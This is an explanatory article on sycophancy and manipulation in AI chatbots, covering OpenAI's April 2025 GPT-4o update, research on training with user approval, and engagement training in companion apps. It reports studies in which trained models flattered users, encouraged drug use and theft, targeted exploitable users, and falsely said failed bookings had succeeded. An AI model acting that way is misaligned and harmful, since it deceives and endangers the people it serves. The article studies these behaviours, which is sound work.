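# Sycophancy, flattery and claims of special status in AI chatbots, and their effects on adults and minors

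## What chatbot manipulation means, and how chatbots are trained

AI chatbots are programs that reply to people in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Companion chatbots use the same technology to play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Both kinds have agreed with users who were wrong and praised bad plans. Some have told users that they had made historic discoveries or had a cosmic mission. Researchers call the underlying tendency sycophancy. Public interest in it grew sharply in 2025, after a faulty update to ChatGPT, press reports about users who lost touch with reality during long conversations, and a lawsuit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide.

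Suppose a café owner tells a chatbot that the morning queue moves faster when she makes all the milky drinks together, and asks whether the idea has other uses. The chatbot replies that she has discovered a hidden law of order that could transform medicine and physics, and that perhaps a dozen people in history have had such insight. Making similar things in batches does save time, and factories have long done it. If the chatbot had told her this and complimented her on noticing, its praise would have been accurate.

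Flattery is praise beyond what an idea deserves. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that someone can flatter without saying anything false, by exaggerating a partial truth or leaving out a flaw. Sycophancy, which includes flattery, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts warrant. It also includes dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects, which involves no praise.

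Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image, rather than agreement with a false factual claim. For example, if the café owner adds that she is selling up and no longer speaks to her sister, who has doubts, the chatbot may praise her for protecting her vision. Nothing she has said warrants that praise, even though no reference work could show it to be false. A claim of special status is a statement that the user has a chosen role, unique gifts, or historic or cosmic importance, such as the chatbot's remark about a dozen minds in history. A sentience claim is a statement or hint that the chatbot is conscious or has feelings. The chatbot would have made one if it had also told the café owner that her questions had woken it up.

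People usually flatter to gain something, such as a promotion, whereas Du and colleagues trace a chatbot's sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement. They describe it as mostly reactive, meaning that the chatbot goes along with a view the user has stated. The café exchange only partly fits this description, because the owner never suggested a law of nature. They also note that other people often witness flattery at work and may ridicule it, while usually only the user sees a chatbot's flattery. Studies they cite found that people warm to a computer's flattery even when they recognise it as insincere.

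### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Flattery can be harmless, and whether it is manipulative depends on how it affects a person's judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that reasoning process, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. They treat deception, which is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. True statements can also be manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of telling someone about real recent plane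 crashes to keep them from boarding a plane.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. The influential account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition is appealing because nobody can consent to an influence they do not notice. But much manipulation is overt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, whose targets usually know what is going on. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds a moral objection: if manipulation has to be covert, the remedy seems to be more vigilant victims, which shifts responsibility away from the manipulator. That objection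 has some force for chatbots, because people respond well to flattery even when they see through it.

Another account, proposed by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978, is that manipulating people means deceiving them or playing on some supposed weakness of theirs. Flattery easily fits this definition, because praise can play on vanity or loneliness. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models, lists "excessive catering" among the ways a model might gain a user's trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that either-or definitions like Rudinow's don't explain what their two halves have in common. Broadening the definition to cover every appeal that bypasses reasoning is no better, because it would count graphic warnings about smoking as manipulation.

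Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to be intentional, and the answer matters a good deal for chatbots because of how developers build them.

### How a chatbot is made

The first stage is pre-training. A program gives the model a stretch of text and hides the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct one slightly more probable. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful kinds. Novels and web pages contain plenty of gurus and con men, and Carroll and colleagues say that the simplest way for a language model to pick up manipulation is by imitating such material.

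A model at this stage completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on example conversations, in which people or other models have written good answers, until it replies like a helpful assistant.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from ratings. Raters see several answers to the same message and pick the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and gives each of the chatbot's answers a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score measures approval, so it reflects truth or benefit only as far as the raters recognise them. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, training can amplify that preference. Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users,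 and OpenAI partly blamed a signal of that kind for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check, which flattery does not affect.

Once a company releases a model, its parameters normally stay fixed while people talk to it, but the text it receives changes. The company or app maker supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see and that may set up a persona. A memory feature may add notes from earlier conversations. The model also receives the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages and the user's newest one, and it writes a continuation of all this text. When the café owner writes again, the text already includes the hidden law of order in the chatbot's own words, and a natural continuation builds on it. A conversation can therefore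 escalate without further training.

### Manipulation without a plan

Carroll and colleagues sort the possible tests for manipulation by an AI system under four headings: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One can find such an incentive by drawing the training set-up as a diagram, with arrows running from the system's action to its reward, and looking for a path that passes through the person. For a chatbot, the path is short. The reply improves the user's mood, and the better mood leads to a thumbs-up. An incentive alone proves little about how the chatbot will behave, because training may never produce behaviour that exploits it.

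They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This definition makes no reference to consciousness and is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke. One version they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because nobody can directly observe what it expects.

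Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, so measuring harm requires a guess about how she would otherwise have fared. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm of process from harm of outcome. In their view, subverting someone's reasoning is always a harm of process, and it is also a harm of outcome if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

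In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training a chatbot on user approval can teach it behaviour that nobody planned. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, talk to simulated users, played by another language model, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model towards the replies that had won approval. In one setting, the users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage them to give in to the temptation.

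The researchers then arranged for only 2 per cent of the users to reward bad advice. The model still learned to encourage these susceptible users while advising the rest sensibly, because clues in the users' background descriptions let it tell the groups apart. If V is the average reward from susceptible users and N is the average from everyone else, training pushes up 0.02 × V + 0.98 × N, so a model that treats the groups differently can raise V without lowering N. The trained model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The models were small and no real person took part, so the experiment does not show how often commercial training has had this result, but it does show that the result can occur without a designer who intends to manipulate users.

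One could still argue that this model manipulated nobody. On a strict view, manipulators pursue their aims through other people, and software has no aims. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out one such view, in which calling an algorithm manipulative is a loose way of talking about the people who design it to have certain effects. Applying the word only to people also keeps the blame on them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that leaves out intent may be too broad, because it would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out actions.

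But people often manipulate without meaning to. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires no more intent than wanting an effect and being reckless about how one gets it. Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the method isn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. A website owner who lets software test page designs and keep whichever sells most may end up with a manipulative page, despite having wanted only sales. On Klenk's account, the aim can be merely a function, so influence can be manipulative without a mind behind it.

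Klenk's account describes the model in the drug-temptation experiment well. Under this account, whether a habit is manipulative depends on why training kept it. If raters approve of answers because they explain something clearly, and training keeps the habit of clear explanation for that reason, the habit is not manipulation, whatever the reward signal. A more practical approach for lawyers comes from *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which suggests looking at the intentions of the designers, the product or the user, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

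### Delusion, psychosis and a contested label

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it and that their community or culture does not share. The café owner is mistaken about her law of order if a physicist friend can talk her out of it, but a clinician might begin to speak of delusion if no evidence can change her mind. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's support for a false belief. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, with symptoms that include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking.

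The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, and by mid-2025 newspapers were writing about "AI psychosis". Several psychiatrists dislike the term. Many of the reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, so the word may be too broad. The term also implies that the AI was the cause, but a person who is already becoming ill may sleep less and talk to a chatbot more. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and there is disagreement about whether psychiatry needs a new one. A more careful term is "AI-associated psychosis", which means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, without implying that the chatbot caused them.

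### What each kind of evidence can establish

A complete and authentic transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote and whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, but not how the words affected the user. Transcripts also do not show how common such conversations are, because people mostly hand them over after something has gone wrong.

Court complaints often quote transcripts, and lawsuits can reveal internal company documents that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint is one side's account. Its claims about what a company knew or what caused a death remain allegations until a court rules on them or the company admits them, and a settlement often leaves them undecided.

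Clinicians write case reports about one patient or a handful. They can record symptoms, medical history and timing more carefully than journalists usually do, and one sound report is enough to show that something happens. But a case report has no comparison group, so it cannot give a rate or show that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Surveys can estimate rates if the sample resembles the population, but they provide weaker evidence about causes. If lonely teenagers use companion chatbots more, the chatbots may deepen loneliness, loneliness may drive the use, or something else may cause both.

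Simulations, including mathematical models and tests with artificial users, can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not that real people respond the same way. Akbulut and colleagues make the same criticism of automated tests in general, arguing that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

Randomised experiments come closest to establishing cause. Researchers assign treatments at random, so any later difference between large groups is probably due to the treatment. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues had some people discuss a question of policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal, while others read information cards. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. Judging a chatbot's effect by counting the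 flattering lines in a transcript can therefore be misleading. Most experiments are short, and researchers are not allowed to set out to seriously harm participants, so nobody will run a trial that tries to induce a delusion. Evidence on the gravest outcomes has to come from chat logs, clinical records and court records.

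## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a Reddit post highlighted by Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and worth $30,000 of the user's money. Another user, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, begged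 ChatGPT to stop after it told them they had "just said something deep as hell".

Most of the examples that spread were funny, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) said that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly because this required no retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The update had been in full service for roughly three days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

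In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that this had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The post of 2 May described the training in much more detail.

### How approval can outweigh quality

OpenAI trains ChatGPT using several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. For the April update, engineers combined several changes they had developed separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

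OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that someone asks for an opinion on a business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval carries a share w of the total weight and quality carries the rest, the rewards are:

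- frank: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two scores are equal when 0.3 = 0.8w, so w = 0.375. The flattering answer scores higher once approval carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, even though quality may still count for more than half of the score. At 30 per cent the frank answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62, and at 45 per cent the flattering answer leads by the same margin of 0.06.

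The threshold is the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality gap and the approval gap, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent. If the flaws in the flattering answer are hard to spot, the quality gap shrinks and the threshold drops. With a quality gap of 0.1, it is about 17 per cent. The example also fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If approval's weight starts at 30 per cent and two changes each add 5 points, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but not after both.

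OpenAI did not publish the actual weights in its account, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal conclusion that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

A click also records the user's reaction at one moment, and the person with the business plan clicks before finding out whether the business fails. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when users get bad news later. It would help less when flattery has changed what users believe, because they may stay satisfied for a long time.

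OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that some users who later described delusional spirals date the start of those spirals to a change that April that let ChatGPT draw on all their past conversations. OpenAI also released model updates in the same weeks, so the users' recollections are not enough to separate the effects of the memory change from those of the updates.

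*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Meta, tested how personal information affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each containing a claim that called for some pushback or qualification, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message. With the profile, the share of answers that wrongly left a claim unchallenged rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. Personal information can therefore increase sycophancy without a change to the model's training. Real memory notes are often sparser and messier than these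 profiles, and the size of the effect in ChatGPT in April 2025 remains unknown.

### The tests that the update passed

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Experienced staff also chatted with the model to judge its manner, a step the company called a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users.

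The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial liked the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

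The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal also favoured answers that users liked. A model that has learned to please people will do well on both measures, whether or not it gives good advice.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions, and that the winner, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back each day. Daily return had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. They report that the objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, which thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

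OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees, who spoke anonymously, are right, the company had a more specific warning than its post suggests. It could also have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

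The rollback did not end the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. The company chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other executives had also received a wave of strange emails from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The three days of HH were therefore at most the most visible part of a longer problem, and they cannot explain the longer cases of that spring and summer.

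In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. By October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

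OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of them tried to build their own versions (*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Developers kept access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

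### Warmth and accuracy

Customers who asked for GPT-4o back told OpenAI that they liked its warmth. Warmth and truthfulness need not conflict, since a good doctor can offer both, but training a model for one may affect the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten answers, ranging from a small Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Before and after this training, they asked each model questions with checkable answers on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

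The original models answered 4 to 35 per cent of questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points in medicine, the largest increase. When the user added a sentence expressing sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Expressing anger or happiness made no significant difference.

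To check whether any extra training on these conversations would have made the models worse, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only such tests would probably have missed the change. Instructing a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

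The researchers trained for warmth partly by using validating language, along with empathy and informality, so some drift towards validation was built in, although the rewritten answers were not supposed to endorse anything false. The tests also used short factual questions, whereas many people ask a warm chatbot for personal advice, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Commercial developers may have better methods for separating warmth from validation.

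The models in this experiment learned to agree more by imitating a friendly style, without any user ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing may already link warmth with softened truths, because people tell white lies to keep the peace. They also suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness during training, an idea that researchers had been testing for several years.

### What raters and reward models prefer

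In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from users who described themselves as holding a certain view, for instance in politics. The models tended to choose answers those users would like. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that this tendency grew with model size. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences were a cause but had not shown it.

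*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether training on human ratings causes sycophancy. The researchers first confirmed the behaviour in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

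Next they examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked, so the raters did not simply prefer flattery to truth.

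The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45 per cent of cases. Human raters also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding, because the sycophantic answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up.

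As Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback and repeated more of its users' mistakes. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training had contributed. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The reward model picked less sycophantic answers when the text it was given opened with a user's request for truthful ones.

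*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy worse. To a first approximation, the change in how often a model agrees depends on the covariance between agreement and reward across the answers the model gave before this training. If each answer is classed as either agreeing or not, the covariance is positive when the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and training then makes agreement more common. The paper proposes preventing training from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the final model as little as possible.

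Newer evidence complicates the claim that human raters like being flattered. Sharma and colleagues had tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also considered whether the user was right, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a correct statement. Across three large sets of human ratings, raters chose the more validating answer only slightly more often than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 in a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

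In one large exception, Chatbot Arena voters still leaned towards the more validating answer, by 23.4 points, when a user's claim about morality or relationships was wrong. The raters from five countries leaned slightly the other way. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena voters are the most like people clicking a thumb in ChatGPT, because they are ordinary users judging answers to their own messages. Moral and personal claims are also where social sycophancy occurs. Even an appropriate preference for agreeing with correct claims can cause problems, because a reward model trained on many such claims may learn to score agreement highly in general. However, the researchers only analysed the ratings and did not train a model on them.

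Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as raters, and the instructions given to these models can introduce the same bias. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for 20 admirable qualities. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained small Llama models, some with raters that followed the criteria and others with raters that favoured the opposite qualities. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the 20 qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, against 36.9 per cent for the others. The gap was small but widened throughout training. The researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce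 such a gap, and 20 qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### Training on simulated thumbs

In OpenAI's update, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one training signal among several. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had already tested what happens when user approval is the only signal. Their experiment with users tempted by drugs was part of a larger project with four settings.

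Training on ratings usually compares answers to the same message, but users who click thumbs up or down have seen only one answer. The team therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. For each answer, KTO divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under a fixed reference copy. Training raises this ratio for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The adjustments shrink once the ratio has moved a long way, following a curve inspired by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people value gains and losses.

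The simulated users rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the team counted the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

The first setting, which resembled therapy, included the users tempted by drugs and others drawn to gambling, theft or violence. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised her plan as clever and described it as only "borrowing against your future winnings". In the second setting, users asked political questions that revealed their leanings, and the model learned to agree emphatically with even the most extreme views.

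The third setting involved deception. Users asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but only the model could see the error, and users tended to rate the model lower if it mentioned one. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. At other times it carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to discourage them from taking the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

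In the fourth setting, users asked whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. Those who went ahead reported a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Here the model gained approval by changing what the user did, whereas in the therapy setting it mostly endorsed a wish the user had already expressed.

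When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, background notes identified them by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up, half of the users were exploitable, and the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour. The model still learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. With these weaker clues, more of the harm reached people who had never rewarded it. The model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and in 20 per cent of conversations with the rest.

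The team tried two remedies. They first mixed in standard safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. The model still scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the remedy made it look safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

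When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They described this as motivated reasoning, in which training had rewarded the behaviour first and the justifications followed. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether it showed a plan to manipulate people.

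The study's main weakness is that in three of the four settings, the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both the chatbot and the user rating it. Some of the learned tricks may therefore work on that model's ratings but not on people. The researchers concede that some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out well, but argue that a small minority of real users who reward bad advice would be enough to create the same pressure. The 2 per cent result supports this argument, provided that real conversations contain clues about who those users are.

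Harmful behaviour also increased when the team repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study with real people from the same year, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. Those people were evaluating answers to factual and programming questions, so the stakes were much lower than in a conversation about addiction. By then, Chai Research, a companion-app company, had published its own work on training chatbots for engagement with millions of real users.

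## Companion apps built to keep people talking

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes general assistants, where a session can end once the assistant has answered a question, from companion apps, which offer a continuing relationship with a character. Replika presents itself as a single caring companion, while Character.AI and Chai let people choose among many characters, including millions that Character.AI's users have created. Because conversation is the whole product, these companies have an especially direct interest in how long, how often and how persistently people use their apps.

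### What long conversations are worth

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases. Longer sessions leave room for more advertisements, and people who come back every day have more reason to keep paying. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, write that many of these apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users over time.

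Character.AI's finances became public after it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. The declaration does not say whether that average predates the end of open-ended chats for under-18s, which the company began phasing out in October 2025. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that month.

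That August revenue comes to about 44 cents per monthly user, and the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Computing made up 45 per cent of its costs, or roughly $6 million a month on these figures, more than its entire revenue. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that every extra reply adds to that bill. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for hours may therefore cost the company money. Lawsuits added to the losses, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without them.

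Companion companies therefore gain most from users who keep returning and paying, and from replies that are cheap to produce. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an investor analysis, partly credits smaller in-house models for Chai reaching about $40 million in annual revenue. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer has bid over $32 million for Character.AI and plans to keep it running, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December.

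### How Chai trained for engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research trained chatbots for engagement. The researchers argued that engagement and entertainment were the critical qualities to optimise in a social chatbot. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they based their training labels on users' behaviour.

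The simplest label depended on whether the conversation continued. In a conversation of ten replies, for example, the researchers could mark the first eight as engaging and the last two as unengaging. Another label counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings.

They then trained a reward model, a small version of GPT-2, on millions of labelled replies to estimate the probability that a possible next reply would earn a good label, given the recent conversation. The chatbot itself was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This process did not change the chatbot's parameters.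 Drafting sixteen replies lengthened conversations further but raised computing costs, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3 per cent.

In a thirty-day test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users the chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. Retention is the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
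|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so a rise of 30 per cent would take a retention rate of 10 per cent to 13 per cent. The replies that prolonged conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back a month later. In other tests, reward models trained on more data lengthened conversations by about 50 per cent. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70 per cent, higher than the gains in the main text. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10 per cent, so at Chai people's behaviour was a better guide to engagement than their stated opinions.

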